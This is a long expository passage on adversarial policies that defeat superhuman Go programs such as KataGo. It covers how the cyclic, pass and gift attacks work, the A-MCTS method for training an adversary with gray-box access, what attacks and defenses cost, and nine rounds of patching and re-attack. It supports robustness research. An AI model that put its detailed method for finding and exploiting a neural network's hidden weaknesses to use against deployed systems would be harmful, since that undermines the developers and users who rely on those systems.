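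Tseng and colleagues give 64 visits as the threshold because they tested later networks. They start from the same estimate of 2,738 and compare their victims with the highest human rating ever recorded, 3,877 in May 2024.

| Network | Visits per move | Estimated rating |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 1 (no search) | 2,738 |
| KataGo, 2022 | 8 | 3,063 |
| KataGo, 2022 | 512 | 4,500 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 64 | 3,951 |
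| KataGo, May 2024 | 64 | 3,967 |
| Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer | 32,768 | 3,863 |
| Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer | 65,536 | 3,974 |

The vision transformer, a different type of network that the researchers trained themselves, needs about a thousand times as many visits as the newer KataGo networks to reach the same level. You therefore can't judge strength from a visit count without knowing the network. The researchers also paid professionals to play three games against the transformer, which won two. The 95% confidence interval for its win rate is 9% to 99%, which shows why researchers rely on chains of programs instead.

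Such chains can produce very different ratings. DeepMind's copy of AlphaZero, which another team had exploited, was not public and had never played KataGo or a human. Wang and colleagues estimated its rating by comparing it with older programs of known strength. One comparison gave 3,174, about 300th in the world, and another gave 3,813, close to the best human. KataGo's margin over the best humans at high visits is so large that errors of this size would not change the conclusion that it is superhuman.

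### Telling an exploit from better play

An adversary could also beat KataGo by being a better Go player, which would be an advance in computer Go but would reveal nothing about hidden weaknesses. To distinguish stronger play from exploiting a weakness, Wang and colleagues looked for non-transitivity, a loop in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats people, and people beat the adversary.

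Tony Wang, a novice, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White, and he also beat the pass adversary by a wide margin. The researchers then put the cyclic adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. One weakness of this test is that the adversary plans its moves by predicting its opponent's, and it was predicting KataGo's moves rather than a human's. The researchers doubt that better predictions would have helped much, because the adversary also did poorly against some other versions of KataGo.

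Elo ratings can't describe such a loop. The adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, which the Elo formula converts to a lead of 620 points. Tseng and colleagues estimate KataGo's rating at about 5,120 with that much search. The adversary's rating would then be around 5,750, or 1,900 points above the best human, yet it loses to beginners.

This also casts some doubt on the estimated superhuman threshold, which assumes that results carry over from one opponent to the next. That assumption seems safe for programs that try to play good Go, but it fails for an opponent trained against one particular victim.

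### The word "superhuman"

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the cyclic attack from the adversary's games and beat KataGo without a computer's help. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong post about the result, argued that the best Go program isn't superhuman because strong human players can beat it.

One commenter replied that a computer deserved much of the credit, because finding the strategy had taken around a tenth of the computing power that went into KataGo. The post's author compared this to beating Magnus Carlsen at chess by using a flaw that a computer had found in one of his favorite openings, which would still count as beating Carlsen. The commenter thought it would be a borderline case if you had found the flaw by questioning a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times.

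The chess comparison leaves out that Carlsen would stop playing the opening after a loss or two, while KataGo keeps playing the same way until somebody retrains it. A human champion with no memory of earlier games, facing an opponent allowed unlimited practice, might also look quite beatable, but nobody can run that experiment.

Wu resolved most of the dispute in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024) by calling strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Gleave told the magazine that his team had started to say "typically superhuman". The two sides were measuring different things. A rating summarizes a program's results against the opponents it normally meets. Wu estimates that the large rings of stones that the cyclic attack relies on matter in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so this weakness barely affects a rating, however badly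 the program plays when one appears.

### What an attack costs

The researchers could also query KataGo without paying its developer or risking a ban. They limited themselves to gray-box access, so the adversary could use the network's output for any position but not its weights. KataGo's developers had also published the networks they saved throughout training, so the adversary could start by training against weak opponents. An attacker of a commercial system would often have none of these advantages.

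Training the cyclic adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 V100 GPU-days, or about 53,000 hours. The team used four kinds of newer or cheaper chips for a total of 933 days, and converted this to V100 time by measuring how fast each kind generated games. At a rental price of $1 to $3 per V100-hour, assumed only for illustration, the attack would cost between $53,000 and $160,000. The pass adversary would cost between $500 and $1,500. These estimates leave out salaries, test games and failed attempts.

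A research group can afford this, but most hobbyists can't. Wang and colleagues call the attack cheap mainly in comparison with the victim, whose training took at least 15,881 GPU-days. Most of the adversary's success came early:

| Adversary's training so far (GPU-days) | Share of KataGo's training | Win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 4.7% | 64.6% |
| 1,206 | 7.6% | 94% |
| 2,223 | 14.0% | 95.7% |

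The second half of the budget added less than two points here, although it also prepared the adversary for victims with far more search.

The attack's size relative to KataGo's training depends heavily on how you measure it. Tseng and colleagues later put KataGo's training at 21,681 GPU-days, which lowers the attack's computing time from 14% to 10% of KataGo's. Measured in games, the attack was under 2%, since the adversary played about a million games and KataGo had played 57 million. The first KataGo networks to beat ELF OpenGo were already superhuman and had needed only 513 GPU-days of training. The attack used more than four times that much, so the percentages are small partly because KataGo had trained for so long.

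An attack's compute is also harder to measure when the attack builds on earlier work. Tseng and colleagues attacked their vision transformer, which had trained for 563 GPU-days, by training the old cyclic adversary for another 409 GPU-days. The new attack took 73% as much compute as the victim if only the extra training counts, and 467% if the old adversary's training counts too.

For anyone worried about real attackers, the resources needed to repeat an attack probably matter more than those needed for the first one. Finding a weakness this way takes a fair amount of resources, but that difficulty protects nobody once the method is public. After Pelrine learned the strategy, he and everyone he taught could use it without repeating that work.

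### Three definitions of robustness

To test whether KataGo could be made robust, Tseng and colleagues first proposed three definitions of robustness. These concern human ability, the resources an attack requires, and the effect of giving the victim more time per move.

A program has human robustness if it never fails where an ordinary human player would have succeeded. The test uses an imaginary observer who knows everything about the game and may hand a few of the program's moves to a person of ordinary skill. The program fails if that person would consistently and intentionally get a much better result. The observer picks the moment because people can't be expected to know when a superhuman program is about to blunder. The person gets no hindsight, since anyone can avoid a trap after seeing it work. "Intentionally" excludes luck, such as when a beginner wastes moves capturing already dead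 stones and happens to remove the ones the trap needed.

The definition applies to a specified set of opponents so that it can exclude absurd ones, such as an opponent that plays perfectly against programs but resigns whenever it detects a human. KataGo clearly fails this standard, because an amateur can see the cyclic attack coming and stop it almost every time. However, a program could still pass if it had a losing line too deep for any human to notice.

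Training-compute robustness is the price of a successful attack. For a program π and a chosen level *p*, it is

R_p(π) = the least compute needed to train an adversary that beats π in at least a share 1 − *p* of games

where the adversary may not use more compute per move than π does. Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so experiments only give upper limits. The table above provides one. An adversary with 750 GPU-days of training won 64.6% of its games, so the patched KataGo's robustness at the 50% level is at most 750 GPU-days, or 4.7% of its own training. The limit on compute per move keeps an attacker from winning just by searching more. It also disqualifies the pass attack's 20.4 GPU-days, because that adversary examined 600 positions per move while KataGo examined one.

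This measure is useless at a 50% win rate if the attacker can copy the victim's weights, because the copy would win half its games against the original without any training, and every program would score zero. The researchers therefore measure it with gray-box access, which doesn't let the attacker copy the weights.

The third definition, inference-compute robustness, is how quickly a program's results against an adversary improve as the program gets more compute per move. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly its results improve against a copy of itself that has a fixed amount of search. If extra search helps much less against the adversary than against the copy, the program can't overcome the attack just by searching more.

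How much extra search helps KataGo depends on the attack. Against the pass adversary, KataGo lost almost every game without search and none with 32 visits. Against the cyclic adversary, increasing search from 4,096 visits to ten million, about 2,400 times as many, raised its win rate only from 3% to 28%. An experimenter who tested only the pass attack would have concluded that 32 visits made KataGo safe. Tseng and colleagues therefore judge a program by the adversary against which extra search helps least.

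## How adversaries were trained to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained their adversaries with a modified version of KataGo's training procedure. Like KataGo, an adversary has a network with a policy head and a value head, searches before each move, and learns from the games it plays. The researchers had to modify the procedure because an adversary only needs to beat one fixed opponent.

The threat model (the assumptions about what an attacker can see and do) gives the attacker gray-box access to a frozen victim. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has this access, even if the developer hides the weights. Besides the win rate, the researchers tracked how much compute the adversary used in training and in play. Otherwise the best attack might have been to train a copy of KataGo for longer than its developers had, or to let the copy search deeper.

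### Learning from games against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues replaced self-play with victim-play, in which the adversary plays a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary's network trains only on positions where the adversary is to move. If it also trained on KataGo's turns, it would partly learn to imitate KataGo, which wouldn't help it find KataGo's mistakes.

The adversary's network had 6 blocks of layers with 96 channels, where a channel is a grid of numbers the size of the board. KataGo's strongest network had 40 blocks with 256 channels and needed about fifty times as much computation to evaluate a position.

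The adversary also started from random weights. The threat model rules out copying KataGo's weights, and the researchers expected a random start to encourage the search for weaknesses instead of just producing a stronger Go player. They once started an adversary from an early KataGo network instead, and it learned the seki trick, which works only against the patched program. This was a single run, so it is weak evidence about which start is better.

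A randomly initialized network loses almost every game against a strong program, so at first it learns very little from wins and losses alone. KataGo's training method eases this problem by also training the network to predict other things, such as which player will own each point at the end of the game. This lets the adversary learn something about Go even from games it loses.

### Searching with the victim's network

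Ordinary tree search uses one network for both players, which makes sense when a program plays itself. An adversary that searched this way would expect KataGo to reply as the adversary itself would. Wang and colleagues therefore developed Adversarial MCTS (A-MCTS), a version of Monte Carlo tree search that consults the victim's network whenever it is the victim's turn:

adversary's turn: take the move *c* with the highest V(c) + a × P_adversary(c) × √N_total / (1 + N(c))

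victim's turn: draw a move *c* at random, with probability P_victim(c)

The first rule is the one KataGo itself uses, where the constant *a* sets how much the search explores. The averages and counts exclude unfinished positions where KataGo is to move, presumably because the adversary's network was never trained on them.

For example, suppose the adversary can set a trap that wins if KataGo ignores it and loses if KataGo answers correctly, and KataGo's policy head gives the correct answer a probability of only 10%. Once an ordinary search finds that answer, it models the opponent as playing it, so the trap's average value falls toward zero. In A-MCTS, about 90% of the walks go through KataGo's mistake, so the trap's value is about 0.9 and the adversary sets it.

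This sampling version, A-MCTS-S, models KataGo as if it played without search. A refinement that also averages KataGo's output over rotated and mirrored boards, as KataGo itself does, worked no better. The recursive version, A-MCTS-R, runs KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree. This is far more accurate but usually takes too much compute. Against a victim with 4,096 visits, an adversary that examines 600 positions would need up to 600 × 4,096 evaluations per move, or about 2.5 million. The team therefore trained with the sampling version.

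The adversary loses some games because its model of KataGo uses less computation. In 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, the adversary lost nine. In five of those, it reached a position where it could have forced a win, but made a mistake that let the trapped group escape. When the team replayed those five positions with A-MCTS-R, the adversary found the right move in two of them by simulating 10 of KataGo's visits, and in all five by simulating 100,000. An attacker with more computing power per move could probably have won more often than the adversary did in the published results.

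### From random moves to a superhuman opponent

To give the adversary opponents it could beat, the team used a curriculum, a series of victims of increasing strength that began with a very early KataGo network. The curriculum for the cyclic adversary had 28 stages, all with the patch that blocks the pass attack. The first 11 used successively later networks without search. The other 17 used the strongest network with 2 visits, then 4, and eventually 131,072. The adversary moved on when it won more than half of its games, a threshold that the team raised to 75% once KataGo began to search. (The DeepMind team that attacked a copy of AlphaZero also increased its victim's search in steps, but did not vary the network.)

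The last stages of training used by far the most compute, because KataGo evaluated up to 131,072 positions for each of its moves. This is why the attack took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of KataGo's training compute, even though it needed relatively few games.

The adversary did not start out with the cyclic attack. A Go expert on the team looked through sample games from the whole training run and found that its way of winning had changed several times:

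| Training steps | How the adversary usually won | Results against KataGo's strongest network |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Short-term captures with no clear plan | Poor, though it beat a very early network |
| About 220 million | Captured a large group that was short of liberties, amid many ko fights and loose stones | Won consistently without search, almost never at 4,096 visits |
| From about 270 million | Mostly captured ring-shaped groups | Won consistently without search, still struggled against search |
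| About 500 to 545 million | Captured rings through longer sequences of moves | Won consistently at 4,096 visits |

The very early network became harder for the adversary to beat as training went on. According to the expert, this network made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of these happened to save the group under attack. Stronger networks ignored the threat and took more points elsewhere. Better ordinary play therefore seems to have made this attack easier.

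### How the cyclic attack unfolds

The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes a typical game against the patched KataGo with 1,600 visits. The adversary, playing White, opens with poor moves, and by move 9 KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at over 90%. A strong human would also expect to win from KataGo's position.

At move 20 the adversary starts building a small square group that looks dead by normal standards. Elsewhere it plays close to the edges and leaves the center to KataGo. The researchers suspect that this helps later, because KataGo is so strong in the center that it ignores several moves there.

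From move 74, the adversary uses its "dead" stones to help encircle KataGo's. Over more than 100 moves, KataGo's stones in the top left form a ring, and the adversary surrounds it from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could still save the ring with moves that someone who had played for a few months might find. The game continues for another 109 moves, and the adversary wins by 83.5 points.

KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before the capture. Sometimes the estimate fluctuates before the capture. In another game on the website, where KataGo had 4,096 visits, the estimate was 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250, and back above 99% at move 254. It fell and recovered once more, then dropped below 1% at move 272, and the adversary captured the group on the next move. The adversary's estimates change much more slowly and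 are less confident.

### Win rates and the effect of search

The final cyclic adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these games:

| KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Games | Adversary's wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | Patched | 1,048 | 1,048 | 100% |
| 1 (no search) | Original | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 1,007 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 973 | 97.3% |
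| 1,000,000 | Original | 50 | 41 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | Original | 50 | 36 | 72% |

The adversary trained only against the patched program but did at least as well against the original, so it wasn't exploiting odd behavior introduced by the patch. It never trained against a KataGo that used more than 131,072 visits, yet it won most of its games against one that used 76 times as many.

The drop from 82% to 72% could be due to chance. With 50 games each, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 69% to 91% and from 58% to 84%. To finish in a reasonable time, KataGo also ran its search on 10 parallel threads at a million visits and 1,024 at ten million. Using more threads for the same number of visits makes a program somewhat weaker, so KataGo may have done better at ten million visits with fewer threads. Even so, the adversary's win rate clearly fell from over 95% at 4,096 visits.

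To test the effect of more search, the team took ten games that an earlier version of the adversary had won against KataGo with 1,600 visits. In each game, they found the last position that KataGo could still have won and let it search that position for longer. It chose a winning move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, and in eight with 500,000.

By the end of its training, the adversary had adapted and could win even when KataGo used ten million visits, so a few hundred thousand would not nearly solve the problem. The team compared 25 of these wins with 25 by the earlier adversary. The average distance between KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture and the capture itself had grown from 6.4 moves to 8.4, and longer sequences take more search to foresee. The team also tested KataGo with a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it still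 chose a losing move in all five.

### Why KataGo misjudges rings

Wu proposed a cause on a Go forum under his username, lightvector (*Ars Technica article about go*). KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information only from neighboring points, and information about a distant stone has to cross the board step by step. Wu's theory is that the network may learn to judge a group by moving along it in every direction and adding up liberties until it reaches the ends. A ring has no ends, so the network would count the same liberties repeatedly.

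A simplified version shows how large the error could be. Number the stones of a group in order from west to east, let l_i be the number of liberties next to stone *i*, and suppose that in every layer each stone passes a running total to its eastern neighbor:

E_i(t + 1) = l_i + E_(i−1)(t)

E_i(t) is the total that stone *i* passes east after *t* layers, starting from zero, and W_i(t) is the matching total passed west. The estimate of the whole group's liberties at each stone is the stone's own liberties plus the totals arriving from both sides. On a line of stones, each total stops growing once it includes every stone back to the end of the line, and the estimate is then correct. On a ring of 20 stones with 6 liberties, a network with 40 layers carries each total around the ring twice, so each reaches 12. The estimate at a stone is then 24, or 25 if the stone has a liberty of its own. If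 an enemy stone replaces one of the ring's stones that had no liberties, the other 19 form a line and the estimate is the correct 6.

To count a ring correctly, the network would need to keep track of which stones it had already counted. This uses more of its capacity and is harder to learn. Learning it would also bring little benefit, because Wu estimates that large rings matter in fewer than 0.1% of games, and even then the group often survives. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, cause no trouble because they are very common and a few layers can cover the whole shape.

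Edited positions support the part of this theory about rings. In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu reported breaking the ring in many misjudged positions while leaving the rest of the fight unchanged, after which KataGo judged them correctly. He could, for example, cut the ring diagonally so that the group inside still couldn't escape. Wang and colleagues made similar pairs of positions by changing the color of one or two stones or moving a stone by one point. These edits barely affected the score and didn't change the best moves, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards completely differently.

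The team also found that two or three of the 256 channels in layer 26 of the network changed across the whole board when an edit opened or closed the ring. The same channels changed in each pair. They did not stand out when the ring was already broken and the edit did not affect it. The adversary builds rings and wins only on boards of at least 12 by 12, which also suggests that its wins depend on the ring.

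None of this shows that the network counts anything twice. The researchers note that the layer 26 channels may be a symptom of the error rather than its source. The literal version of the theory also has a problem, because KataGo's software calculates liberties and gives them to the network as part of its input. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* gives this as one reason for studying Leela Zero instead, which has to work out liberties itself.

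In a comment on that post, Wu suggested that the networks probably track something less exact than liberties, closer to the number of moves an opponent would realistically need to capture a group. He recommended looking instead at eyes, the enclosed empty spaces that make a group safe once it has two. If the network counted a single eye twice around a ring-shaped group, it would treat a group in serious danger as permanently safe, which would fit KataGo's 99% confidence.

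Wu put the chance that his general account was right at more than 70%, even if some details were wrong. He argued that convolutional networks handle rings badly and that self-play contains too few rings to correct this. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) slightly supports the claim about convolutional networks. It examines a position with a circular pattern and describes stones spread that widely as extremely hard for such networks to recognize. But Tseng and colleagues found that a program built on a vision transformer also lost to cyclic attacks, so convolution can't be the whole explanation. The shortage of rings in self-play now looks like the more important cause.

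### Other Go programs

The team also tested the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo with 80,000 visits. The adversary still predicted its opponent's replies as if it were playing KataGo, so its predictions were often wrong.

These win rates are low but hard to explain without a shared weakness. According to Gleave and colleagues, the best human players would struggle to win even 1% of games against such programs. By the Elo formula, winning 3.5% of games corresponds to a deficit of about 576 points. ELF OpenGo's estimated rating was around 4,395, so a normal player with this record would be rated about 3,820. That is close to the rating of the best human in the world, but the adversary loses to novices.

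Wu tried misjudged positions on four independently trained AlphaZero-type programs, and all of them made the same error. He therefore thinks that the misjudgment carries over very well between programs, but that the attack carries over less well because each program plays differently earlier in the game. For instance, a program that always tries to win by as many points as possible may ignore more of the attacker's moves and be easier to trap.

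### People using the attack

To play the cyclic attack himself, Pelrine, who is about a 6-dan amateur, first sets up a small group and lets the program surround it, which creates the ring. He then surrounds the ring from outside and secures the capture before the program reacts. Throughout, he must hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. According to PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex*, Pelrine made moves in the corners to distract the program, and he called the strategy "not completely trivial" but not "super-difficult" to learn.

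The project's page *Human games* lists his results. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits, and the KataGo network was newer than the one the adversary had trained against. He won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. On a public Go server, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customized KataGo run by someone outside the team. It was the strongest program available there at the time. He also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

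Pelrine also gave JBXKata005 a head start of three, five and then nine stones, and won each time. With nine stones, a top human player would be almost certain to beat anyone, human or machine. The extra stones made the attack only slightly harder to set up, because they surrounded Pelrine's first group from the start. His encirclement was full of holes, and the program could easily have saved the stones inside it, but it never did. The nine-stone win was only one game, though luck is unlikely to explain a win from so far behind.

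Pelrine's plan worked with either color, against different networks and amounts of search, and from starting positions with as many as nine extra stones. The programs must therefore misjudge a very large class of positions, reliably enough for a person to plan around it. A win by a memorized sequence of moves would be much weaker evidence of this, because such a sequence fails as soon as the program plays a different move and may reveal an error in only a handful of positions. Go programs had known weaknesses of that kind. Many of them misplayed certain variations of a complicated opening called the Flying Dagger, and Wu dealt with this by adding a large collection of those variations to KataGo's training.

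Because people can beat KataGo by copying only the general idea of the adversary's strategy, the adversary's wins can't depend on stone patterns as fragile as the tiny changes that fool image classifiers. The weakness must lie in something that people can recognize on the board.

Pelrine also needed much less access to the program than the adversary did in training. He didn't need its weights, its network's output, or thousands of earlier games against it. Wang and colleagues conclude that an attacker could develop a strategy on an open program and then use it on a closed one. Other players have since done roughly that, using the cyclic attack to beat FineArt, a strong Chinese program whose network is not public.

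## How defenses for KataGo were tested

KataGo's developers began patching the cyclic weakness in December 2022. Tseng and colleagues later tested those patches along with two defenses of their own. All three defenses beat the original cyclic adversary nearly every time but lost to new adversaries trained against them, mostly through variants of the cyclic attack.

### Why the original adversary is a poor test

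Any single opponent's win rate against a program is only a lower bound on how exploitable the program is. The bound is especially weak when the opponent replays an attack the defense was trained against, because a low win rate then shows little more than that the training worked. For instance, the patch against the pass attack stopped the pass adversary completely but left KataGo open to the cyclic attack.

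In an adaptive attack, the attacker trains against the defended program itself, so the defense can't have been designed with that particular attack in mind. A successful attack shows that the program isn't robust, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker stopped training too early.

Tseng and colleagues used the same attack method as Wang and colleagues, again giving the adversary 600 visits per move. To save compute, they usually fine-tuned an existing adversary by continuing its training against the new victim.

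### Training on hand-made positions

In December 2022, KataGo's official training run began using hand-written positions based on the original adversary's strategy as starting points for 0.08% of its self-play games. KataGo plays both sides from there and learns from the result. Wu added more positions as online players found new versions of the attack, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

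The defense worked well against the original adversary. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that by May 2023, KataGo could beat it in 1,882 of 2,000 games while playing without search. But Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the adversary against the May network, and it then won 47% of games against KataGo playing with 4,096 visits per move.

Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on a network from December 2023, which had received about 3.3 times as much of this special training. A fine-tuned adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. In February 2024, Wu added positions from that attack to the training data, and the attack's win rate at 4,096 visits fell to 3%. The researchers then fine-tuned another adversary against the network from May 2024, and it still won 56% of games at 65,536 visits by using a larger, oblong ring.

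| KataGo network | Win rate of an older adversary | Win rate of the new adversary at 4,096 visits | New adversary's training compute as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 5.9% (KataGo without search) | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 0% | 65% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 3% (KataGo at 4,096 visits) | 75% | 9% |

The last column includes training that each adversary inherited from earlier ones. Fine-tuning the larger-ring adversary took 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of the compute used to train KataGo, and its win rate was still rising when the team stopped. The December adversary had needed 1,098 GPU-days of fine-tuning. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that KataGo had become easier to attack. Tseng and colleagues guess that the December adversary learned slowly because it trained against a long series of opponents and happened to settle on a narrow attack that was hard to improve.

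The December adversary built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. The researchers suspect that KataGo's extra training had left fewer versions of the attack that still worked. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy the attack against KataGo with 512 visits. In the game he won, one of his moves threatened both the ring and some other stones. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, suggests that such a natural-looking move kept KataGo from detecting the danger to the ring. The larger ring was much easier to copy, and Pelrine used it to beat the December network on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

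### The gift attack

To look for a different kind of weakness, Tseng and colleagues also took an early version of the original adversary, from before it had learned to capture rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network. It won 91% of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones. Its training used 6% as much compute as KataGo's.

The trick depends on the rule against recreating an earlier position. KataGo has a single stone in danger and adds a second one next to it. The adversary captures both with one stone. KataGo would normally capture that stone in return, but the rule forbids this because it would restore the board to how it was before KataGo added the second stone. The adversary prepares the position so that capturing the two stones also saves a large group of its own that should have died.

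In one game on the website, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones for capture at move 206, when doing so was still harmless, and kept offering them. At move 344 the offer revived a dead group, and the same thing happened on the other side of the board at move 366, which decided the game.

KataGo receives the exact version of the repetition rule as input, along with a marker for every move the rule forbids. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, Wu reported that the network's predictions in these positions don't change when the rule changes. He explained that the exact version of the rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. Similar shapes come up in normal games, where the moves occur in a different order and the gift does no harm. His best guess is that the network generalizes from those cases and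 misses the rare exception.

KataGo needs to look only two or three moves ahead to see the mistake, so search finds it more easily than the danger to a ring of stones. The adversary's win rate drops sharply above 1,024 visits. Pelrine copied the attack successfully against KataGo without search, but failed at 256 and 512 visits. After Wu also added positions from this attack to the training data, the adversary lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

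The weakness behind the gift attack probably existed before the patches, though nobody had found it. Wu checked older networks and found that they misjudge the same positions. The attack therefore doesn't really fit the view of one commenter on the 2023 account by Gleave and colleagues, who compared such patches to squeezing a balloon, where training against one exploit only moves the weakness elsewhere.

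### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Tseng and colleagues then automated the cycle of patching and attacking KataGo. They started with the 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary and ran nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary until its win rate leveled off, then trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo. They used the ninth adversary only as a test and did not train KataGo against it.

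KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Preliminary tests had suggested that about 90% of the training data should come from self-play. With 80% or less, KataGo often became weaker at normal Go, and with 95% or more, it learned the defense more slowly. KataGo learns to choose moves from both sides of a self-play game but from only one side of a game against the adversary, so playing 82% of games against itself gives (2 × 82) / (2 × 82 + 18) ≈ 90% of the data on choosing moves.

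This is far more adversarial training than KataGo's official run included, and it made the network somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the final version lost 66% of its games against the network it started from. It was still clearly superhuman, with an estimated rating of 5,017.

In every round, KataGo quickly learned to beat the adversary it was training against, winning over 95% of games at 256 visits. It rarely reached 100%, even though these adversaries play very poor Go. It also remained good at beating all earlier adversaries, probably because its training data still included games from every round.

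The ninth adversary nevertheless won 59% of games against the final version at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, though it had never trained against a victim using more than 512. Its training, including that of all the adversaries it descended from, used 26% as much compute as the victim's.

A real attacker wouldn't have this line of adversaries to build on, so the team also trained an adversary without access to the intermediate rounds, starting from the same early version that had led to the gift attack. With less than 5% of the victim's compute, it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

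The adversary had learned another cyclic attack, which the page *Iterated adversarial training* describes. It gets KataGo to build bamboo joints, which are two pairs of stones with two empty points between them. These connections are normally very secure, because if the opponent plays on one of the empty points, the owner plays on the other. Here the joints become part of a large ring. Once the adversary has surrounded the ring, it threatens to split one of the joints. KataGo protects the joint, but this fills its own last liberty, and it loses the whole ring on the next move. It could have saved the ring by capturing any of several enemy stones that had only one liberty left.

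Another new adversary, fine-tuned from the original one, passed on its first few moves. It won 91% of games against a victim with 512 visits and 5% against one with 4,096. Both adversaries used slightly more visits than a victim with 512, but that doesn't explain their wins, because even without search, they and the gift adversary won between 13% and 29% of their games against victims with 512 visits.

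The low win rates at 4,096 visits could mean that KataGo became more robust or that the adversaries' training stopped too early. Tseng and colleagues say that training is hard to forecast, since the original adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The ninth adversary's 42% win rate also shows that the final KataGo was still vulnerable at high visits.

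### Replacing the convolutional network

Wu had suggested that KataGo misjudges rings because its convolutional network passes information across the board step by step. The page *Vision transformer* notes that every Go program known to be vulnerable to the cyclic attack appears to use such a network. A vision transformer instead divides the board into small squares, and in every layer each square can use information from all the others.

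Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer vision transformer entirely on games between transformers, so it couldn't pick up mistakes from KataGo's games. It played at the level of top professionals with 32,768 visits. The original adversary, which had not been trained against it, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. A fine-tuned version of the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits and found this the easiest of his attacks on the defended programs.

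The researchers also trained a small convolutional network in the same way for comparison. The adversary trained against the transformer beat this network too, so its attack didn't depend on anything specific to transformers. Both networks became vulnerable early in training and lost more often to the original adversary as they got stronger at Go. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, so transformers may be slightly more robust at a given strength.

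The adversary also beat the transformer on 13-by-13 boards, where rings are shorter, which suggests that the transformer's weakness isn't simply due to 16 layers being too few to follow a large ring. The team also constructed an 11-by-11 position that the transformer misjudged. Black was winning, but at 512 visits the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, that estimate fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the transformer judged the original position correctly.

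These results rule out convolution as the sole cause and make self-play a more likely one. The transformer's loss to the professional Ryan Li, who played the Flying Dagger opening, also supports this conclusion. The transformer had trained without the examples that Wu gave KataGo and had developed the same weakness as early versions of KataGo.

Transformers did better in an independent test. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, published in 2025, compared a purely convolutional network with a hybrid that also has transformer layers. Both learned from a million games between strong human players instead of from self-play. They then played the original adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The adversary beat the convolutional network in 70% of games and the hybrid in 24%.

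The hybrid was also better at predicting who would end up owning the stones in the ring. On a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black, its mean squared error was 1.07, compared with 2.58 for the convolutional network. Always predicting 0 would give an error of 1, so the hybrid did about as well as that baseline and the convolutional network did worse.

Nobody trained a new adversary against the hybrid, so the 24% was measured against a fixed attack. The games also started after the ring had formed, so they tested whether the network could escape the trap but not whether it could avoid it. The study suggests that transformer layers help a network recognize rings when it learns from suitable games, but self-play may provide too few such games for the layers to make a difference.

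KataGo has since moved to transformers. According to the project's update log, the first official release with transformer networks came out on July 29, 2026, and the main training run began switching to them in late August. The developers describe the new networks there as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones, whereas Tseng and colleagues had found their transformer weaker than convolutional networks with the same amount of search. The log contains no reports of attacks on the new networks. Their ratings come from games against other KataGo networks, so the ratings provide almost no information about this weakness.

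### What the defenses cost each side

Stopping any single attack took little compute. Over the nine rounds, training KataGo to resist the adversaries took 282 GPU-days, while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The average was 31 GPU-days for a defense and 568 for an attack, and one defense took only 8.

Tseng and colleagues think the offense-defense balance favors attackers, although the 18-to-1 ratio seems to suggest the opposite. That ratio only covers defenses against attacks that already exist. To fix a weakness before anyone exploits it, a defender has to find it first, and so must also do the work of developing the attack. The attacker can also respond to the finished defense, and needs only one weakness that the defender has missed.

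The defenses made some attacks take more compute. The original adversary had quickly gone from beating KataGo at low visits to beating it at high ones. Against the version that had been through nine rounds, the adversary without access to those rounds stopped improving after 1,401 GPU-days, when it won 4% of games at 4,096 visits. But at a low 256 visits, the same adversary won more than 60% of games after 500 GPU-days, which was less compute than the original adversary had needed to learn to beat the undefended KataGo. The nine rounds therefore seem to have helped KataGo mainly when it could search deeply.

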